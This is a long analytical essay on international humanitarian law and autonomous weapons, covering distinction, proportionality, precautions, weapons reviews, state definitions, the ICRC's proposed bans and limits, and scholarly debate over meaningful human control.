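# An International Legal Standard for Human Judgment in the Use of Autonomous Weapons

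## What the law asks of the person who uses force

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. Police forces mostly work under human rights law, which is stricter about killing. The main treaties of humanitarian law are the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977. Many of its rules are also customary law, which binds every party to a conflict regardless of which treaties it has signed. The rules place duties on people, above all the commanders who plan an attack and the soldiers who carry it out.

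Machines can now take over part of that work. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions for a human to approve. Militaries already use both. States have debated autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Much of the debate is about human judgment, meaning a person's own assessment, in context, of whether a use of force is lawful and right. States disagree about how much of it must remain and when a person must exercise it.

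### One strike on a hotel

Suppose a commander hears that enemy soldiers are sleeping in a hotel in a contested town, and thinks about bombing it.

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians as such. A tank is a military objective by its nature. A hotel is normally civilian, and its use makes it a military objective only if that use contributes effectively to military action and destroying the hotel would, in the circumstances at the time, bring a definite military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, first published its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* in October 2025. The paper uses a hotel that temporarily houses troops as an example of how quickly an object's status can change. The hotel becomes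 civilian again when the soldiers leave. In case of doubt, the law presumes civilian use.

The person using force must also distinguish among the people inside. The night porter is a civilian. A soldier who is unconscious from his wounds, or who clearly surrenders, may not be attacked. A white flag at the window may not be enough to establish surrender, because the United States and Canada regard it as an offer to negotiate, while France and Belgium regard it as surrender.

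Now suppose the soldiers are there, along with the staff and two families. Proportionality forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the commander anticipates. Both are forecasts. The harm includes foreseeable knock-on effects, so if the blast is likely to cut the water supply to the clinic next door, the harm to its patients counts. The advantage depends on the wider battle. Attacking a company of infantry gains more on the eve of an assault than when the company is going home. No formula exists for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so someone has to judge beforehand, on the information reasonably available, whether the harm would be excessive. A commander who took care but turned out to be wrong has not broken the rule.

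The duty to take precautions in attack applies both before and after the commander orders a strike. The commander must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. Where several targets would bring a similar advantage, the commander must pick the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both military and humanitarian considerations. For the hotel, that could mean another drone pass to count the people in the lobby, a smaller bomb, or a strike on the soldiers' trucks outside town instead. If a school bus pulls up at the door while the aircraft is on its way, and the likely harm is now excessive, the attackers must do everything feasible to call off the strike. The ICRC therefore considers instructions issued in advance insufficient by themselves.

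The state also has a duty, which may arise years earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A reviewer of the hotel bomb would ask whether its guidance can direct it at a single building and whether its blast stays within limits. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is indiscriminate by nature, and its use is unlawful everywhere.

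According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025. The United States and Iran have signed but not ratified it, and Israel has done neither. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a continuing debate over whether customary law extends the duty to review new weapons to states that have not ratified the protocol. The United States has in any case run its own reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol existed.

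A commander who uses an autonomous weapon instead of the bomb faces the same questions, but earlier and about more possible strikes. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match with a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. Whoever switches it on does not choose which object will trigger a strike, and probably does not know when or exactly where the strike will happen. So the ICRC argues that the user must assess, when activating the weapon, every strike it could make across the whole area and period in which it is active.

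A careful officer may manage that at sea, when the weapon is set to attack the signature of an enemy submarine. It is much harder in a town, where a hotel full of soldiers has the same outline as a hotel full of refugees. The ICRC similarly points out that a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

### Where an autonomous weapon begins

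Governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. The United States defines them broadly. Under a 2023 Department of Defense directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator watches it and can override it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the "standard view" because the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many scholars hold something close to it. The paper also points out that the definition covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar, and even landmines. Many of these weapons are decades old, and none needs artificial intelligence.

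Under US policy, semi-autonomous weapons attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but it can be unclear what counts as selection. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then finds and attacks them one by one, it is unclear whether a person has selected those targets.

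How an army chooses to run a weapon also matters, because a weapon capable of acting autonomously can be operated as a semi-autonomous one. The American arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as needing only a supervising operator, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must approve each engagement.

China would ban a far narrower class. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five traits of an "unacceptable" system:

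- It carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings, so that its abilities grow beyond what humans expected.

The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) observes that this threshold leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. The ban would also add little to existing law, since a weapon that kills regardless of target is already unlawful as indiscriminate. The systems China calls "acceptable" stay under human control, and humans can suspend them at any time. Some weapons fit neither description, such as a missile that does not learn but that nobody can recall after launch.

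Britain for a time used an even stricter definition. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared twelve official definitions and found that this one differed from those of Britain's partners. They argue that such a pledge concerns hypothetical machines and does not cover the weapons that engineers are building. Britain has since adopted less strict wording.

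The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself as early as the 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition. But China's ban would not cover it because it does not learn, and Britain's old definition would not have covered it because it does not understand anyone's intent.

Lundgren and Wood think a broad definition suits basic norms about control but is too coarse for detailed rules, because it puts a missile interceptor and an armed hunting drone in the same category. They object more strongly to definitions that require a weapon to learn or rewrite its own behaviour in the field. No reviewer could test such a weapon adequately, so adopting the definition would decide the question of legality before anyone had argued it. They propose a broad base definition to which lawmakers add terms for the type of target, the setting and so on.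 This seems the most workable approach for a treaty, provided that the added terms are not used to narrow the base definition.

Software that only advises a human falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, so the ICRC leaves it out of its analysis. Suppose a program combines intercepted calls with drone video and puts the hotel at the top of a list, an officer approves the entry, and a pilot drops an ordinary bomb. This attack involves no autonomous weapon, and people still bear the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The officer can make a real assessment with the underlying evidence and an hour to read it, but mostly cannot with only an address, a score and a queue of forty more entries.

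Just Security also notes that AI agents that plan and test courses of action for a commander do not fit clearly into the Pentagon's categories. A standard written only for weapons would not cover these agents, but one written for human judgment could cover both.

### Judgment and accuracy

Many states, lawyers and campaigners claim that accurate results are not enough, and that an attack is lawful only if an accountable person has judged it lawful.

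Two strikes on the hotel show the difference. In one, an officer weighs the intelligence and the likely deaths, and orders the attack. In the other, a machine picks the building and nobody weighs anything. Both kill the same soldiers and spare the same families. Boulanin and colleagues describe two ways of reading the law that give different answers. If the law regulates only effects, armies may combine humans and machines as they please so long as the effects are lawful, and the two strikes are equal. If it also requires evaluations by human beings, the strike that nobody weighed is unlawful however well it turned out. (Which reading describes the law already in force is itself in dispute.)

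The rules give the claim some support, because the outcome of an attack does not settle whether it was lawful. The careful commander who is wrong about the number of civilians has complied, while a commander who bombs the hotel without checking has broken the duty to verify, even if by luck only soldiers are killed. The treaty text also places several precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and words such as "excessive" require a value judgment as well as a measurement. Defenders of automation can answer that a program might also verify a target, and that engineers can translate at least some of these value judgments into thresholds that a commander sets in advance. This answer is stronger for verification than for "excessive", because a threshold for the latter would have to anticipate every mix of people, place and military purpose.

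Accountability also supports the claim. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, applies only to natural persons. A war crime also requires a guilty state of mind, which a court cannot look for in a machine. In 2019 the CCW's expert group adopted the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

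This only partly supports the claim. A court could hold an officer responsible for switching on a weapon even if the officer never assessed the strike that followed. Boulanin and colleagues note that the 2019 principle concerns human responsibility rather than human agency. Responsibility may also be spread across commanders, operators and engineers. Critics fear that if everyone is partly responsible, no one is fully responsible. Defenders reply that modern armies already make decisions at several levels, and that this works as long as the chain of command is clear about who decided what.

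Taddeo and Blanchard summarise the argument from dignity as a claim about how the decision to kill is made: if a machine makes it, that violates the dignity of the person killed, however sophisticated the machine. Of the three arguments, only this one would still apply to a perfectly accurate and fully traceable weapon. It is also the hardest to turn into a rule, because people who think mainly about results do not share its starting point.

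Russia has argued in the CCW talks that autonomous weapons remove errors caused by an operator's mental state or moral attitudes, and so make unintended attacks on civilians less likely. This is a serious objection to requiring human judgment. If machines did mistake fewer civilian hotels for barracks, requiring humans to identify targets instead would lead to more deaths. Some states and experts take a middle position, that humans alone bear the legal duties but may, and perhaps ought to, rely on machines where that reduces harm. That looks sensible in the hotel case, where the software would count the people in the building and the officer would decide whether their deaths would be excessive. But it is hard to say when an officer relies on the software so much that the decision becomes a formality.

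### A standard that outsiders can check

Even if every army agreed that a person must judge each attack, outsiders would struggle to find out whether a person had done so. An externally validated standard is meant to solve this problem. States or other parties agree on the standard together, rather than one state or company setting it alone, and someone other than the user checks compliance. A defence ministry's own directive does not qualify, however strict, because the ministry can rewrite it. A software company's terms of use do not qualify either.

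Additional Protocol I is a multilateral treaty, but states mostly check their own compliance. Article 36 gives no concrete guidance on how to conduct a weapons review, and Boulanin and colleagues report that, as of 2021, relatively few states were known to conduct them regularly. The Lieber Institute says compliance rests mainly on national self-assessment, with limited oversight from the ICRC, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court. China publishes very little about its reviews, and other major powers share little about the autonomous weapons they are building.

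Before the strike on the hotel, an independent laboratory could test how often the targeting software mistakes civilian buildings for military ones. Afterward, an outside investigator could obtain the record of which officer approved the attack, what the officer saw and how long the decision took. Such a record cannot prove that the officer thought about the families inside, but an approval three seconds after the alert would be good evidence that the officer did not.

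Four questions show how close a proposal, a national rule or a contract comes to such a standard:

- **Which legal rule does it rest on?** A duty under the law of armed conflict binds the commander at the hotel whether or not the commander's government likes it. A policy binds only until the government changes it, and a contract binds only those who sign.
- **What ethical reason does it give?** If the reason is fewer civilian deaths, a sufficiently accurate machine could satisfy it. Accountability requires a person who can answer for the strike, and dignity requires that a person made the decision to kill.
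- **What technical safeguard does it demand?** This means a property built into the weapon or its software, such as a limit on the area or time of operation, a means of deactivation, or a tested error rate. A weapon that shuts itself off after ten minutes leaves less time for the soldiers to leave the hotel and for civilians to move in.
- **Who outside the user checks compliance?** The answer has to name a body, and that body needs access to the weapon, its test results or the records of the attack. For the strike on the hotel, as things stand, there would probably be no such check unless a court or a fact-finding mission took up the case.

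## The Red Cross proposal and the dispute over existing law

The ICRC has been asking states for a treaty on autonomous weapons since May 2021. In a position paper that month, the ICRC (2021) recommended banning two kinds, those whose effects the user cannot predict and those that target people, and limiting all others. This combination is known as the two-tier approach. According to *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC sent its recommendations in June 2021 to the chair of the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body in which states have discussed the subject since 2017.

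Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, wanted new rules both to clarify how existing law constrains autonomous weapons and to supplement that law, including on ethical questions. States must agree to a supplementary rule before it binds anyone, whereas a rule that only clarifies the law describes duties armies already have, whether or not their governments sign a treaty.

### Two bans and a set of limits

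The ICRC's proposed bans have hardly changed since 2021, but its proposed limits have become firmer. Some limits that the 2021 text offered only as examples are requirements in the October 2025 position paper.

| Limit on | 2021 position | Reissued position paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets | Limits, for example to objects that are military by nature | Only objects that are military by nature |
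| Time and area | Limits on both | Limits on both |
| Scale | Limits | Limits, including on the number of strikes |
| Situation | Limits, for example to places without civilians or civilian objects | Only places without civilians or civilian objects |
| Supervision | Effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation | The same as far as feasible; otherwise the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself |

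The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons builds on the existing prohibition of weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC reasons that users who cannot understand, predict and explain what a weapon will do are in effect firing without knowing what they will hit. Users have to know how the weapon's sensors work, what its target profile contains, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception could change the result. The ban would cover weapons that are unpredictable by design and the use of otherwise predictable weapons in places where their effects are unpredictable.

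The ICRC names weapons that incorporate machine learning, and some swarms, as likely examples of unpredictable weapons. Its reasoning is strongest for software that changes its behaviour after activation. An image recogniser that engineers trained, froze and then tested is a harder case. Its individual outputs may be impossible to explain, and a treaty would have to specify whether good test results are enough. The treaty would also have to specify how much unpredictability to allow, since artillery shells scatter too and the proposal requires only "a reasonable degree of certainty".

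The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people rests partly on existing law, under which a person's protection from attack can depend on intent. A civilian stealing rifles from an army base loses that protection during the theft if he is taking them for the enemy, but not if he plans to sell them. A sensor may also be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to aim it. The ICRC adds that a swarm unable to recognise when people are surrendering or wounded could violate the ban on denying quarter, which means fighting so that there are no survivors.

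The paper does not claim that every use of autonomous weapons against people would be unlawful. It calls it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations, and an argument from risk gets weaker if sensors improve. In 2021 the ICRC put "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" ahead of the legal reason for this ban, whereas the later paper leaves ethics outside its scope. So the ban on targeting people probably adds to existing law more than it clarifies it. The ban is also narrower than the ethical reason might suggest, because a weapon that homes in on tanks would remain legal even though it kills the crew.

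The limits are closer to what armies already do. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. The rule about civilian objects would still be very restrictive on land, where nearly every battlefield has a farmhouse or a power line. Armies couldn't use an autonomous weapon against a tank company beside a village, though a pilot might still be allowed to attack it.

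The ICRC's proposal is modelled on the law on mines. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because they detect a person or vehicle and explode without anyone's intervention. A 1907 treaty required certain sea mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. In 1980 and 1996 states restricted landmines, with measures such as fencing, monitoring and time limits. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that these restrictions were not enough and banned mines that a person sets off, but anti-vehicle mines stayed legal. An exemption in the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions comes close to what the ICRC now wants for autonomous weapons. It covers some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

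The ICRC considers early bans the most successful, and cites those on certain exploding bullets (1868) and blinding lasers (1995), which states renounced before anyone had fielded them. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because armies already own autonomous weapons and are developing more. The ICRC also says anti-personnel mines have survived because some military powers will not give them up before their potential adversaries do.

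None of the proposed rules provides for an outside check on whether a weapon's user complies. States would agree on the standard, but each army would still decide for itself whether an area was free of civilians.

### Why the ICRC thinks people must make the assessment

The ICRC bases its proposed limits on the claim that, under existing law, only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. It reasons that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law can work only through human decisions. It also argues that the rules on precautions require value judgments and address the people who plan an attack. On this view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must decide whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on, and must answer for that decision.

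But an autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human act. If people must make the assessment, they can do so only before they switch the weapon on. The ICRC therefore treats each strike on a person or object as an attack that begins at activation. Lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, and the ICRC supports its view by citing the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays a mine.

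The duty described earlier, to assess every possible strike in advance, follows from this. Nobody could do that for a weapon that roams a city for a week. Such an assessment is possible only when the targets, area and time are so tightly limited that few outcomes are possible, which is why the ICRC wants those limits in a treaty.

Most of this depends on the premise that people may not hand the assessment itself to a machine. The treaty text does not state that premise, and it goes further than the claim that the law addresses people, which hardly anyone disputes.

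### A radar that moves

Proportionality is a good test of the argument, because an assessment that is right when a weapon is activated can be wrong an hour later. Suppose a commander plans an air raid for noon. At eleven she releases a loitering weapon over farmland to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence radars. The weapon is a drone that circles until it finds a target. The radars stand in empty fields, and destroying one could save several aircrews. The expected civilian harm is close to zero, so the strike is clearly proportionate.

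At 11:20 fog forces headquarters to cancel the raid. Ten minutes later a radar truck drives into a village inside the strip and parks beside a clinic with its radar on. The weapon detects the emission, finds a match and dives. The truck is still a military objective, so the attack is not unlawful on that ground. But the weapon has not registered the cancellation of the raid, which reduces the military advantage of destroying the truck, or the truck's position beside the clinic, which increases the expected harm to civilians.

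On the ICRC's account, the commander should have allowed for this at eleven. The duty covers all reasonably foreseeable changes, and a mobile radar moving is foreseeable. She should have kept the village out of the strip or set a shorter time limit.

She might reply that the strike was part of a larger operation. Several states, including France, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom, hold that military advantage must be measured for an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for loitering weapons that hit radars as part of one complex attack on an air-defence system, but insists that the attack be a finite event with defined limits. In the example, the larger attack no longer exists by 11:20, so the military advantage of this strike alone would have to justify the harm to the clinic.

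The commander also has a duty to do everything feasible to cancel an attack that has become disproportionate. If the weapon has no recall link, she has no feasible way to cancel the attack. The ICRC argues, however, that choosing an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. The law may therefore have required her to choose a weapon that could be recalled. A built-in safeguard such as a timer does not satisfy the duty merely by existing.

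The example supports the proposed limits better than it supports the premise behind them. A strip without villages, a 20-minute limit or a working recall link would have prevented the strike. A weapon that recognised the clinic and turned away would also have prevented it, even though no person would have assessed anything after eleven o'clock.

### Does the law require a human at all?

Some lawyers think the premise is wrong. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the debate has focused on how much human control to require, when the real question is whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. On this reading, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which contains the rules on precautions, requires an analysis but does not require a human to do it. Future weapons might do the analysis as well as people, or better.

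The idea is older than that article. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman wrote in 2013 that a machine's selection of a target does not in itself violate the law of armed conflict (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025, *Programmed to Obey*). They added that autonomous weapons might prove more discriminating and precise than humans for some purposes.

In Jensen's version of this view, the law regulates the analysis behind an attack as well as its outcome, though the view is often summarised as the claim that the law regulates only outcomes. A machine that hit the right building by luck would not have done the required analysis, and neither would a reckless officer who did the same. Jensen's claim is therefore consistent with the point that a careful commander who turns out to be wrong has broken no rule.

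Jensen also denies that states have agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. He finds that their positions vary widely, and that the parties to the CCW have not acknowledged such a requirement. Britain, for example, has asked for evidence that existing law is inadequate, and has suggested that the concern may instead be whether machines can meet the law's standards. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, regards the law's focus on people as a product of its history. In 1977 only people could plan an attack, so the drafters of the protocol had little reason to consider anything else.

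The ICRC can point to more agreement than this suggests. In 2019 the CCW's expert group affirmed that "human judgement is essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with the law. In 2022 a group of 70 states stressed the need for human beings to exert appropriate control, judgment and involvement. But neither text specifies when that judgment must be made, so an officer who sets the parameters and switches the weapon on has arguably supplied it. The lack of consensus also weakens the opposing view, since states have not agreed that they may hand the whole analysis to a machine.

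Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, raises a more detailed objection. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides an attacker's duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. In a planned NATO operation, these tasks may take weeks and involve many people. Analysts develop a file on a possible target, a headquarters validates it, a commander approves it, and the crew positively identifies the target just before firing.

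The duty to verify a target applies to the particular object being attacked. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not fulfil it if the object the sensor detects is a lorry. Sari concludes that the duty continues until someone or something has identified the object about to be struck. That object is still unknown when a soldier activates an autonomous weapon, so nobody can complete the verification at that moment, which is when the ICRC wants it done. Sari thinks the same holds for proportionality, because nobody can weigh the harm and advantage of striking an unknown target.

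If only people may make legal assessments, and one of those assessments necessarily comes after activation, no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept that conclusion. The ICRC and most states do not, so in Sari's view they have to give up the premise that only people may make legal assessments. He finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves verification for people. The article places that duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack, but does not specify what tools they must use. A program can apply even the presumption of civilian status in case of doubt, by holding fire whenever its confidence drops below a set level.

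Sari still thinks the law requires people to verify a target when they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine, other things being equal. His reason is that planners must do everything feasible to verify targets. If human involvement would slow an attack until almost all its military advantage was lost, he would let the machine perform all four tasks, provided that it verifies targets reliably enough and that the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely humanitarian harm.

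Sari sees a few ways to comply with proportionality. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person who makes the assessment, which takes time. It can make the assessment itself, but he reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot do this. Or it can break off the attack as soon as it detects a risk to civilians or their property. That would have spared the clinic, but the weapon would also abandon many attacks on radars because of nearby farmhouses.

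Several scholars whom Sari cites reject his starting point. Richard Moyes calls programming a machine to identify and attack military objectives "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law". Sadjad Soltanzadeh argues that respect for legal norms logically cannot be delegated to a machine, however capable. Damian Copeland observes that words such as "recognise" and "doubt" in the treaty presuppose human cognition, so a state may read them as requiring people to perform or directly control the functions concerned. Read strictly, the positions of Moyes and Soltanzadeh seem to lead to the same dilemma.

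The ICRC could give a better answer by using one of Sari's own examples, the Israeli Harpy. This radar-hunting drone compares the emissions it detects with a library of hostile radars and aborts if the radar switches off. The operator settles the target's legal category before launch, and the emission that the drone looks for is the feature that defines that category. Sari accepts that the match therefore "calls for no separate judgment about the object's identity", which is close to the ICRC's distinction between technical tasks and legal assessments. If the weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, none of its remaining tasks is legally difficult.

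His other example is harder for the ICRC. It is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael that uses deep learning to recognise types of target. An operator normally assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, ranks the targets it finds and chooses among them. It would use learned visual features as a proxy for the legal category, so any mismatch could lead to an unlawful strike. The ICRC's rules would tightly restrict such a weapon or ban it as unpredictable, whereas Sari's test would depend on how well it performs.

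On the treaty text alone, Sari seems to have the stronger argument about delegation, since a duty addressed to people does not usually forbid them to use machines to carry it out. The ICRC concedes that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law, and cites this disagreement as a reason for a new treaty. For now, the two positions differ little in practice. Under both, a commander may not release a weapon whose strikes she can neither foresee nor control, and neither side trusts today's software to weigh civilian lives. If the software becomes good enough, Sari's reading would permit strikes that the ICRC's forbids.

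### What the Martens Clause can carry

In cases that treaties do not cover, lawyers sometimes turn to the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of principles that include "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience". The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and Additional Protocol I repeats it. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* describes an ICRC meeting that tried to assess whether the clause's principles could allow weapons to have power over life and death. The ICRC's later position paper excludes the clause from its scope.

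Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, use the clause to make an argument that would hold even if machines followed the rules better than soldiers do. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires them to. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was allowed to shoot but did not, partly because of the trousers.

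Armies of people are selective in using the force the law permits. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons, which do not have second thoughts, could use all of it against every lawful target, all the time. They regard the freedom to hold back as part of the principle of humanity, and argue that the Martens Clause could turn it into a requirement of human control, meaning that a person must be able to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon is engaging a target.

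They concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their argument and that a weapon programmed to show restraint would weaken it. Another difficulty is that a commander can also hold back, by not launching the weapon. The army would keep the freedom that the law leaves it, although the man with the trousers would no longer benefit from it.

Shany and Shereshevsky do not extend the argument to AI decision-support systems, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendations keeps the formal ability to refuse them. That ability may make little practical difference when the officer has a long queue of targets and no time to check them.

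A precedent suggests caution about how much the clause can support. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, and relied on humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. Key states and commentators largely rejected it. The International Court of Justice, in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, found no rule that makes the legality of a weapon depend on specific authorisation, so a new weapon is not banned just because the law does not mention it.

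Shany and Shereshevsky also warn that if humanitarian lawyers can derive new duties from humanity, military lawyers can derive new permissions from necessity, for instance to bomb a militant group's financial assets or to refuse consent to relief operations. They would prefer a treaty, and that seems right. The clause gives states a reason to write a rule and may lead a court to read an unclear rule in favour of the victims, but it is too vague to make an unwilling army accept a ban.

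### Policing and force outside war

Human rights law leaves less room for autonomous weapons than the law of war does, because it never permits lethal force against people merely for belonging to a category. In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy soldier for being one, even if he is asleep. Under human rights law, police may use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat.

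A man carrying something in his hand might run towards an armed robot at an embassy gate. A human guard might shout, step back, or see that the object is a phone. The robot would have to judge the man's intentions, how urgent the danger is, and whether anything short of shooting would stop him. The ICRC's method of assessing every possible strike before activation does not help here, because the threat that could justify the shot does not exist at that point. The operator also cannot settle the legal category in advance, as is possible with the Harpy, because no shape or signal defines an imminent threat. Only a machine that could make the whole assessment by itself would be adequate, and that is far harder than recognising a radar.

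Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, went further. He argued, as Shany and Shereshevsky recount, that the right to life includes a right to a dignified life, and that using weapons against a person therefore requires a deliberate human decision. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, took up some of his concerns in General Comment 36, published in 2019. The Committee said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, and that states should not develop them and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right.

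Heyns and Shany both sat on the committee at the time, so the comment is not independent support for their views. It puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon but does not decide whether the state can meet it. Shany and Shereshevsky read it as recommending a human rights impact assessment, comparable to a weapons review, without deciding the result in advance.

Human rights law continues to apply during war. Where it conflicts with humanitarian law, the more specific rule normally prevails, and in combat that is usually humanitarian law. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that the two do not conflict here, because humanitarian law does not address whether a person must make the decision to kill. Human rights law could therefore fill the gap, as some scholars already think it does for privacy and data protection in wartime. They admit that human rights law has almost never governed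 targeting decisions in combat, and that states may not accept the argument. They also do not treat the right to life as absolute, so a weapon that complied with the law much better than soldiers do might still be justified.

The argument is more convincing the further the use of force is from a battlefield. An occupying army that runs a checkpoint, or a unit that hunts a suspect in a city at peace, is doing something closer to police work than to fighting a tank battle.

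The ICRC's paper does not cover law enforcement, even during a war. A treaty built only from the paper's clauses would leave the embassy robot to be governed by human rights law, which at least provides some outside review. In much of Europe, for example, the family of a person killed by the police can take the state to the European Court of Human Rights if the national courts give them no remedy.

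## A scholarly model of meaningful human control

A state that agrees with the ICRC that people must judge each attack still has to work out what a person must know, decide and be able to do for that judgment to count. Since 2013, many attempts to answer this have used the phrase "meaningful human control". The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, made the phrase central to the debate through a series of reports and policy papers. It wanted international law to require such control over each attack.

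The idea of meaningful human control interested more governments than calls for an outright ban had. Diplomats can understand control without technical training, and they can discuss how much of it a weapon needs without first agreeing which weapons are autonomous. The phrase is also vague, so governments with different aims could all use it. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to guarantee meaningful human control over autonomous weapons' "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The United States and some other military powers resisted.

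The vagueness of "meaningful human control" was a problem because it allowed conflicting interpretations. The Dutch government held that commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack, which would let a drone search for targets for hours after the last human decision. Others would allow no autonomy at all, which would outlaw the automatic guns that ships have long used against incoming missiles.

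### Three jobs for a person

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) starts from the purpose of human control. The paper is by Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law in Cagliari, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology in Naples. They take three common arguments against autonomous weapons and derive from each a task for a person. They consider control meaningful only if people perform all three tasks.

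One job of the human operator is to be a "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunctioning weapon before it attacks civilians or causes excessive harm. This role follows from the legal duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that a person would easily avoid. So even if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers, a person could still catch some of them. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that an army which removes this person has taken all feasible precautions. Image recognition has improved a great deal since those tests, so the argument now depends on whether machines still make errors that people would notice in time.

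Someone must also be an "accountability attractor", a person whom a court can hold criminally responsible if the weapon's use breaks the law. This role responds to the argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. Suppose a weapon fires on an ambulance. The commander can say that she neither wanted nor foresaw such a strange error, and so lacked the guilty mind that a war crime requires. The programmer can say that nobody could have tested the software on every possible battlefield, and the official who reviewed the weapon can say that his part was small. If all three are telling the truth, nobody is guilty, even though the same act would have been a war crime if a soldier had chosen it.

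The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks that careful deployment solves this problem. In her view, a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where it can meet the conditions for a permissible killing, and a commander who uses it elsewhere is to blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that a commander may not be able to tell where the weapon can meet those conditions. They borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, under which a commander controls an outcome if it would follow from her order in every relevantly similar situation and would not occur without the order. To know that she has such control, she must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind. She becomes less confident of this as the area gets more crowded and the weapon stays in the air longer.

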